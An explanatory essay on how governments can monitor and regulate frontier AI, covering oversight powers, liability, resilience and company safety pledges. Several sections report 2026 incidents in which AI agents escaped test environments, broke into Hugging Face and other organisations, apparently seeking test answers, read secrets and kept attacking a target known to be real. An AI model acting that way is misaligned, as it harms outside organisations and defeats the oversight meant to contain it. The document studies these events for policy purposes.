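# Government monitoring of AI: how much responsibility states should take, and how far it can serve individual needs

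## What it means for a government to monitor AI

A government monitors artificial intelligence (AI) when a public authority gathers information about an AI system, its maker or its use in order to notice danger or harm. The information can come from a form a company fills in, a laboratory test, an inspector's visit or a patient's complaint. Some authorities have oversight, which means they monitor AI and can also act on what they find by ordering a repair, fining a company or taking a product off the market.

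Most of the current debate concerns general-purpose models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A company trains such a model on vast amounts of text and other data so that it can answer questions, write software or operate other programs. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time, and laws define them by thresholds, usually the amount of computation used in training. The developer builds the model, and a deployer, which may be a different company such as a bank, uses it in a product or service. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) treats the user as a further party with a separate role, so knowledge about one model is divided among all three.

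Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic set out an early and full proposal for government monitoring of AI in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They criticised governments for learning about AI through occasional consultations with experts, and proposed permanent staff and tools instead. Their model was the testing of face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project found that commercial systems performed unevenly for people of different genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. A year later NIST, the US standards agency, tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and published the disparities it found. Neither project needed the power to punish companies. Whittlestone and Clark also ruled out privileged access to companies' internal information, so governments would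 examine only what an ordinary customer could get, though laws have since gone a good deal further.

### What an authority can watch

An authority can monitor the AI company, the computing power the company uses, the model before release, the model in use, and the people who use the model.

The company is the broadest of these. An authority can ask who decides on a release, how well the company guards its models against theft, and what its safety framework contains. This published document sets out which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) favors regulating companies over models, because developers alter their models almost weekly and a rule about "the model" soon has nothing fixed to apply to. Developers also use highly capable models inside the company, partly to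 automate AI research, and an authority that waits for a public release misses this use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that such internal use faces limited outside oversight.

Computing power is easier to see because it takes up space. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, and relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. Running the finished model takes only a few chips. By monitoring hardware, governments can therefore detect that somebody is building a large model, but they learn much less about what people do with it afterwards. Legal thresholds also focus on training. The European Union presumes a risk of large-scale harm when training uses more than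 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a US order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. Ansari shows that neither threshold attaches any duty to the computation used to run a model, although a developer can get more ability out of a smaller model by letting it compute longer on each question.

Before release, testers can look for dangerous abilities while faults are still fairly easy to correct. Harm can occur even at this stage. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked three organisations, a week after OpenAI disclosed similar incidents (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026).

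Once in use, AI models meet conditions that no tester anticipated. Governments also know little about which industries rely on which systems, as *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) describes. AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with other software and little human intervention, make monitoring harder. Developers can build agents to record everything they do, which in that respect makes them easier to follow than human employees. But outsiders see little of those records, and agents work too fast and in too great numbers for older methods of supervision, according to *Governing AI Agents* (2025). *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) considers three remedies: identifiers that mark an agent as an agent, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. It also discusses their implications for privacy and the concentration of power.

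Governments can also monitor the people who use AI and what they ask it, which means monitoring citizens as well as AI. Ansari notes that checking individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that checking a training run does not. But users are also an important source of information, because they are often the only ones who know what happened after a conversation ended.

### What an authority may do

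A state can have three degrees of power over any of these: the right to be informed about it, the right to demand information and inspect it, and the right to stop it.

An authority with a right to be told receives whatever information the law lists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies announce a frontier training run in advance, describe their physical and computer security, report large data centres, and share the results of safety tests. This right also covers incident reports, which are notices that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) surveyed 24 countries and found relatively stable arrangements for incident reporting in fewer than 30 per cent, or seven at most. Even a good reporting system has the weakness that the company writes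 the report.

A legal right to demand information and carry out inspections makes governments less dependent on what developers choose to disclose. Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and information from developers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists other methods, including outside evaluations, site inspections, auditors based inside the company and protected channels for whistleblowers.

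A right to stop lets the authority block a model's release or have the model withdrawn. Article 93 of the same Act allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Licensing applies this power earlier by requiring a developer to get an authority's approval before releasing a model, or even before building it.

The degrees of monitoring depend on one another. An authority that can stop a model but cannot inspect it has to rely on the company's own account or on rumour. If it can inspect the model but has no power to stop it, it can influence the company only through publicity and persuasion. Publicity was enough to get IBM to act, but it may not be enough where a company stands to lose a year's revenue.

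### From self-regulation to state control

Arrangements also differ in how much they leave to the companies, which depends on who writes the rules, who checks compliance, and who punishes breaches. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) described much of the range, from voluntary self-regulation and certification, through regulators with powers to detect and penalise breaches, to requiring a licence to develop or deploy frontier AI. Later proposals and laws have added options between self-regulation and licensing.

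| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The companies, alone or jointly | The companies | Customers and public opinion |
| Private certification (Ball's proposal) | Private bodies that the government authorises | The same private bodies | Courts, though certified companies gain protection from some lawsuits |
| "Trust but verify" (California) | The state requires disclosure; companies design their own safety practices | Government bodies | The state |
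| State regulation | The state | State inspectors | The state, after a breach |
| Licensing | The state | The state or a body it approves, in advance | The state, which can also refuse permission |

Ball's scheme is voluntary. A developer that opts in must meet a higher standard of care, and in return gains protection from lawsuits over what its customers do with the model. California's Senate Bill 53 is compulsory for the companies it covers. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the law relies on these companies to devise and disclose their safety practices because they hold much of the technical expertise, and it gives government bodies the means to verify what they claim.

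Independent verifiers, private bodies that check a developer's safety claims, have no fixed place on this scale. They may be approved by the state or hired by the developer. If the developer picks the verifier, decides what it may see and has a say over publication, the arrangement is close to self-regulation. If the state guarantees access, the verifier does part of the state's monitoring. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the verifier relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest it could rule out serious deception. According to the paper, the upper two levels are not yet feasible, so for now even a good verifier has to take a fair amount on trust.

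State control does not bring knowledge with it either. A licensing office without testers of its own depends on the applicant's paperwork.

### One bad answer, from the data centre to the patient

A hypothetical case shows who could notice a fault in an AI system, and when. A developer trains a general-purpose model, and a health company uses it to build a free chatbot for patients. The chatbot has one serious fault. When a patient's asthma attack is getting worse but they can still speak in full sentences, it recommends seeing a doctor within two days. A doctor would send the patient to an emergency department at once.

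During training, a government can observe little besides hardware. An authority with a right to be notified learns that a large model is coming, and an inspector at the data centre could confirm its size, but neither learns how the model will handle questions about asthma. Stopping the training run would block every use of the model without any medical evidence to justify it.

The company's papers are more informative. If its safety framework covers cyberattacks and biological weapons but not everyday medical advice, an official could notice that gap by reading it months before release. An official who can demand internal records might also find an unanswered message from an employee who saw the asthma error. If the authority had the right to stop a release, it could delay this one until the developer had tested the system's medical advice.

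An authority that only receives the test scores will probably see good ones. One that runs its own asthma cases has a better chance of exposing the fault, at the stage when it is easiest to insist on a repair. But these tests may not settle the matter, because a model that does well alone can do badly when people use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,298 participants in the United Kingdom. Given written medical scenarios, three older models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. They often left out symptoms or did not take up a correct suggestion. Results on standard medical exam questions had not predicted this.

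After release, many more people can notice faults in an AI product, and some of them need no legal power to do so. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, on 7 January 2026. Within seven weeks, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) had published an outside test of it, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. In 33 of 64 answers to emergencies, the service recommended a doctor's visit within one or two days instead of the emergency department, and 28 of those 33 concerned an asthma attack. This finding needs some care, because the format of a test can affect the measured failure rate. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six other models the basic versions of the same four emergency cases. The models rated the urgency too low in 17 per cent of answers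 in the original multiple-choice format and in 50 per cent when they replied in their own words, though every free-text answer that rated it too low still recommended care the same day. An official who relied on a single form of test could withdraw a sound product or pass a faulty one.

In the invented case, the authority might first hear of the fault through an incident report from a hospital. If it had the right to demand the health company's records, it could then find out how many patients had received the same advice. If the chatbot were an agent that booked the appointments itself, its log would record each wrong booking. The authority could order the chatbot's withdrawal, but patients who have no other help would lose its advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on consultations that doctors had sent to specialists. Depending on the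 system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, compared with 37 per cent for doing nothing. Patients describe their troubles less exactly than doctors do, so these figures may not apply to a public chatbot, but they show that withdrawal also carries risk.

The patient may be the last to find out about an error, because more than four fifths of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues counted were omissions, which leave no alarming sentence for a user to report. If the patient does complain, the authority learns of one case. It could demand the conversation, but that is also confidential medical information. A right to stop doesn't help here, because the patient has done nothing that anybody should stop. That leaves a claim against the company. CBS News has reported two real lawsuits of this kind, in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man,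 lawsuit against OpenAI claims* and *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. Both are allegations, and they became public only after the harm they describe.

### Two questions

Government monitoring of AI raises two questions, how much responsibility states should take and whether centralised oversight can meet a particular person's needs. The first is partly about timing. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may fix bad rules in place, while one that waits leaves the public exposed. The second arises because the official who sets a standard for millions of users will meet hardly any of them.

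The answers can differ because some harms threaten everybody and others affect one person. An authority can protect everybody from a catastrophe, such as an epidemic engineered with a model's help, without knowing anything about them as individuals. For harms that are widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference recommends testing before deployment and setting danger thresholds in advance, and a central body is well suited to both tasks. A refused loan or a harmful conversation concerns one person, and whether the refusal was wrong depends on that person's income and history. Averages hide such cases. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, two participants described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to a chatbot. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

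A person could therefore want strong national powers over frontier models and still doubt that the authority holding them will ever help a particular borrower. The borrower needs redress, which can mean an explanation, a correction, a new decision or compensation, and an authority could prevent every catastrophe on its list without providing any of these.

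## Why a company's own interest may leave risks unwatched

The main argument for giving states more responsibility is that a company bears only part of the harm when something goes wrong. When it decides whether to run a safety check, it compares the cost of the check with its own share of the harm. Society bears the whole harm, so it would gain from some checks that the company has no financial reason to run. Economists call the part that falls on other people an external cost.

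Suppose that a check costs 20 million dollars and reduces the chance of a 2 billion dollar loss from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected loss falls from 60 million dollars to 20 million, a saving of 40 million, which is twice what the check costs. If the company would bear only a quarter of the loss, its own expected saving is 10 million dollars, less than the cost of the check, so it declines, even if nobody there is reckless or dishonest. The company would accept if it bore more than half of the loss, because half of the 40 million saving equals the cost of the check.

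In general, let C be the cost of a check, L the loss, d the reduction in the probability of that loss, and s the share of the loss that the company bears. Society gains from the check when d × L is greater than C, but the company gains only when s × d × L is greater than C. In the example, the company skips checks that cost between 10 and 40 million dollars, although society would gain from them. It still pays for checks that cost less than 10 million, so it does not follow that companies neglect safety altogether. The same reasoning does not justify a government requirement for a 50 million dollar check, which would cost society more than it saves.

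Companies' risk disclosures to investors also focus mainly on harm to the owners. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it devoted 93 of 335 pages to risk factors, including deadly weapons and AI acting on its own, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The company wrote that safety measures might lag behind its models, which could bring "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" and hurt its business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company said little about the risks to everybody else. This is partly because the filing exists to inform investors, but a government that relied on it would learn little about what the public could lose.

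### The agent incidents of 2026

Several tests in 2026 harmed organisations that had no part in them. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in an internal test of hacking ability had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the test answers. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California later alleged in a complaint that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

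The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found its three break-ins, the earliest from April (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). A misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left an internet connection open, so the models did not have to break out of their test environment. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, and they mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. One model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

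Meta also reported breaches, and there have been far more lesser incidents. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which models had acted in ways that outside evaluators would find problematic. Most of these are not known to have harmed anybody, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the total is a poor measure of danger.

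The breaches clearly harmed outsiders, but it is less clear that the companies had weighed that harm and decided against preventing it. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and that the staff on duty decided the test could continue. But the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, so the company had its own reasons to watch them. Anthropic concluded that it and its partner could have checked the internet connections beforehand and read the logs more closely. Such precautions take fairly little effort, and a company should take them even when it bears only a small share of the harm. Some of the failure therefore looks like ordinary carelessness or a poor estimate of what the models could do.

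OpenAI introduced stricter controls after the breach "at the cost of research velocity", and a company with strong rivals may find slower research harder to accept than extra spending.

### Competition and the price of care

Suppose the hypothetical check also delays a product, and a rival wins customers worth 15 million dollars in profit during the delay. The check now costs the company 35 million dollars, so the company would make the check only if it stood to bear more than seven eighths of the possible loss. The check still costs society 20 million, because the 15 million has only moved from one company to another. If every company had to make the same check, none could gain customers by skipping it.

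*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such a contest affects safety when only the first to finish benefits. In the model, n teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

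When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams settle at a safety level of one half and five teams at one fifth, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If enmity (e) falls to one half, two teams take full precautions, while five still run a 60 per cent risk.

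More rivals usually mean more danger in this model, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for much more than risk-taking. If all teams learn one another's capabilities, the risk with two teams and maximal enmity rises from one half to two thirds, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues did not include a government in the model, but their result suggests some caution about publishing how far each developer has got. Confidential reports to an authority would not give rivals this information.

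The percentages are not forecasts, because real AI companies sell competing models side by side and some customers pay extra for reliability. Precautions therefore do not always slow a company down. Still, Anthropic described a similar pressure when it told investors that added safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the same filing, concluded that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators unilaterally but slow its development only if the whole industry did.

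On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by a later count (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company, writing that the world may at some point need to pace AI's advance (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

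The letter is good evidence that insiders do not expect one company to slow down alone, but weaker evidence for any particular form of state control. The signatories asked for the means to slow down, which is a smaller request than a pause or a licensing system. Employees of large companies may also benefit from rules that small competitors can't afford to follow.

### Knowledge inside the company

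Outsiders see only what a developer releases about its own tests, logs and alarms. According to California's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, and had made 27 of them public. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with the attorney general. One European lawmaker complained of learning about the Hugging Face breach "from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

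A company can also be wrong about its own risks. In the invented example, suppose managers believe the check would lower the chance of a loss by half a percentage point, when it would really lower it by two. They would expect the check to save 10 million dollars and turn it down, even if the company had to bear the entire loss. Making the company pay for more of the harm would not correct this mistake, though better information might. Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for up to three months, until the company learned from a competitor's misfortune what to look for. An authority that collected reports from every developer could pass on such warnings sooner, without depending on one company's willingness to disclose embarrassing incidents.

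Officials can also misjudge the figures, and they usually start out knowing less about the technology than companies do. Anyone arguing for state control therefore has to show that private pressures on companies are too weak.

### Reputation, customers and insurance

Fear for its reputation can make a company careful without government involvement, and the 2026 incidents give this idea some support. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Anthropic published an account of break-ins that two of the victims had not discovered, when it could have kept silent. But reputation depends on news, and it is a weak incentive when the public cannot tell which company was careful. Anthropic listed a serious incident involving any frontier AI among the risks to its own business. If a careless developer can damage a careful one's reputation, part of the reputational harm falls on others, and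 each company has less reason to prevent it.

Customers mainly push a company to protect them. OpenAI said that the July incident had not affected its customer data, its products or the availability of its service. A customer who believed this had little selfish reason to leave, since Hugging Face bore much of the trouble. The pressure should be stronger when users are the victims. Mills reported that OpenAI agents also leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, and a company has an obvious commercial reason to prevent such leaks.

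Insurance could in principle close much of the gap. An insurer that expects to pay for harm to outsiders charges a careless developer more, so the developer pays for the risk before any harm occurs. But the insurer must understand the risk well enough to price it and have enough money to cover the claims. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise. Insurance also covers harm to outsiders only where the company can be held liable in court.

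### When lawsuits are enough

If victims could always sue and recover all their losses, s in the formula would equal 1 and the company would choose the same checks as society. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, an economic analysis of accident law, Shavell (1983) identified four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault can pay for the full harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

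Liability often makes better use of what a company knows, because a company that expects to pay for harm can judge for itself which precautions are worth taking, without needing an official to tell it. Liability also tends to be cheaper to run, since courts deal only with the few cases that end in harm, while inspectors have to visit careful and careless companies alike. Lawsuits work well for ordinary accidents, where the victim knows who caused the harm and the company can afford the damages. Shavell concluded that the case for direct regulation is much stronger for activities that pose large hazards to health or the environment.

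Ability to pay may explain the quarter share in the invented example. A company with assets of 500 million dollars cannot pay more than a quarter of a 2 billion dollar loss, however many lawsuits it loses. The chance of escaping a lawsuit also reduces the share a company expects to pay, and the two effects multiply. Suppose the company can pay for 70 per cent of the harm and has a 60 per cent chance of facing a successful suit. With either limit alone, it would still buy the check. Together they reduce its expected share to 42 per cent, so the check would save it only 16.8 million dollars and it declines. A court could multiply the damages to make up for victims who never sue, but this does not work against a company that has run out of money.

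Whether a large developer could pay for a disaster it caused depends on the size of the disaster. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds at 131 billion dollars, so a 2 billion dollar judgment would hurt the company without ruining it. For harm on that scale, the limit on what a company can pay matters mostly with small developers. An engineered epidemic or a long failure of the electricity grid could cost far more than even the largest developer owns.

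Even modest harm can be difficult to trace to its cause. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI, and asks what a court could do about an agent that had copied itself to a rented server and no longer had an owner. Nobody has yet documented such an agent. Unnoticed break-ins, like those by Anthropic's models at the two organisations, are a more immediate problem because victims will not sue over a break-in they don't know about.

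Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack in September 2026 (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). A recent Californian law helps such plaintiffs by barring the defence that an AI acted on its own. California's attorney general filed the state's own suit in November. OpenAI's spokesman responded that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

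California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a fiftieth of the cost of the hypothetical check. The court may count differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to surrender profits and change its practices under court order. The demand to change practices resembles regulation more than compensation. The attorney general served an investigative subpoena before suing, so even this lawsuit relied on a state's power to demand information.

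In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell assumes that regulators set imperfect rules because they know too little about the risk, and that liability gives companies too little incentive to be careful because some are never sued or cannot pay in full. He finds that either can work better than the other, but that using both is generally best. For AI, this suggests that states should set minimum precautions against the largest dangers and rely on the threat of lawsuits for what the rules leave out.

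### Making the loss smaller

Safety checks make a harmful event less likely. A society can also invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from one. Suppose that backups and faster detection cut the loss in the invented example from 2 billion dollars to 500 million. The check would then save an average of only 10 million dollars, so it would no longer be worth its price of 20 million to the company or anyone else. A government that looked only at developers could end up paying for checks when it should have paid for resilience.

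Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely only on making models behave well or on keeping them from people who would misuse them. This is a serious objection to putting most public money into monitoring frontier companies. A hospital with good backups has some protection against any attacker, including one using a model from a foreign developer that local inspectors cannot visit.

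The incidents of 2026 partly support their view. Hugging Face's own security team and software agents detected the intrusion and stopped it. In one of Anthropic's cases, a public software library automatically removed a harmful package that a model had uploaded, but the package had already run on 15 real systems in about an hour. The organisations that noticed nothing had no such defence. Resilience also takes time to build, and *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

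Resilience also raises the question of who should pay. OpenAI and other technology leaders had publicly urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. The law group that sued OpenAI cited that appeal when it accused the company of shifting the harm from its unsafe decisions onto others. If a hospital has to buy protection against agents that escape from a developer's tests, the developer has passed on part of the cost of its work. A government could charge developers for some of this protection or fund it from taxes. Resilience also cannot undo some losses. Spare hospital beds would save lives in an engineered epidemic, but not the lives of people who died before doctors recognised the disease.

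## What AI companies have promised and how much they have kept

An AI company that regulates itself usually makes a public pledge, writes a safety framework that turns the pledge into procedures, tests its models and publishes a report. Rivals, customers and journalists can then put pressure on the company if it falls short. Different people can notice a breach at each step, but few of them can penalize the company for it.

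### Public pledges

In July 2023, seven companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find faults, share information about risks, guard their models against theft, reward outsiders who report security flaws, and publish what their models can and cannot do. The promises were often too vague to tell whether a company had broken them, the White House did not arrange for anyone to check, and a company that did nothing risked only bad publicity.

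In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined how far the 16 companies could show that they had kept their commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting threats from insiders. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own documents, published by 31 December 2024, showed it had met. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 per cent. The average was 53 per cent.

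The companies scored lowest on their commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights has a copy of the model. The companies averaged 17 per cent on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The 11 companies that scored zero may still protect their models, because Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found too little public evidence, and companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements private. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. Some signatories hardly develop models, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, and may have scored higher partly because the commitments suited them better.

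About a year and a half after the first companies signed, the public could confirm on average only about half of what the companies had promised. A high score does not show that the pledge changed anything, since a company may have been doing the same things before it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish, six months after signing, what it has done about each commitment.

### Safety frameworks and the promise to pause

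A safety framework is more precise than a pledge, so outsiders can compare it with what the company does. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted largely of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

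The company judges for itself whether a model has reached a danger level, so its own staff are most likely to notice a breach. The company can also rewrite the framework. Anthropic went through five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in less than two and a half years, ending with version 3.0 (2026).

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause developing and releasing a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. The promise had already been weaker than many people thought, because a footnote in the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones. The first version had allowed this only in an extreme emergency.

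Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite, although its announcement did not mention the pause. Its tests had been inconclusive. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and it concluded that no company could achieve some of the later safeguards alone.

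Williams and Freund describe two further arguments. Anthropic expected that if it stopped while less responsible developers carried on, it would fall behind them and so lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a danger level, because admitting it would have triggered expensive duties or even a pause.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), outside reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. OpenAI wrote in a 2025 update that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported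 that the same update made compulsory testing for disinformation voluntary. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no AI company can slow down by itself without action from regulators.

These reasons fit Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, but they are also convenient for the companies, which a pause would have hurt.

Nobody could penalise Anthropic for the change, but it lost some trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such commitments worthless. Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest revision to a promise the company would not keep. They also pointed out that it had kept all its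 existing safeguards.

Their argument is reasonable as a judgement of Anthropic's honesty, but it is less comforting for the public. The company withdrew the promise before its models reached the higher danger levels the promise was meant for. If a developer can cancel a commitment once it looks too burdensome, a government cannot rely on it.

### Tests inside the company

Most safety testing happens before outsiders have seen the model, so employees are the first who could notice a skipped test or an ignored bad result. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives called for faster testing, which was done without adequate security checks. In 2025, The Decoder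 had already cited reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4, its main model of 2023.

Managers largely decide what happens after an employee raises a concern. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its policy. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that advises on risks, but the company's leadership can override it. Employees can also go to a journalist or an authority, at some risk to their careers. The Future of Life Institute found that, of nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Its reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that bars a person from speaking ill of the company.

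Outside testers could notice problems that employees miss or dare not report, but they often arrive late. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders completed some tests only after its staff had been using the model widely. An agent can cause harm during that period, as the break-ins of 2026 showed.

### Published reports and the AI Safety Index

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a report describing its abilities, the tests and the safeguards. A specialist reading it can notice a missing test or a weak argument. A false figure is much harder to detect, because the reader would need access to the company's records or to the model as it was before release.

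Anthropic's revised policy adds a Risk Report every three to six months, in which the company judges the overall risk and explains why it decided to go ahead. The reports also cover models that only its own staff use, if Anthropic decides that they pose significantly more risk than its public ones. Williams and Freund welcome the reports as a step that no other frontier company has taken in a structured way, but they write that the company is "grading its own homework" when no independent review is required. The policy requires one only when a model is exceptionally capable and Anthropic considers that it has removed a significant amount from the report's public version.

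The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes an index that grades AI companies. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblower protection. They used public documents, press reports and a questionnaire, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades.

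Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. None of the nine scored above a D+ on plans for controlling AI that equals or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

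The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure. A careful but secretive company could therefore score below a careless one that publishes more. The institute did not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely publish this information. The reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed. The evidence stopped at 3 June 2026. The reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, and within weeks the company disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test.

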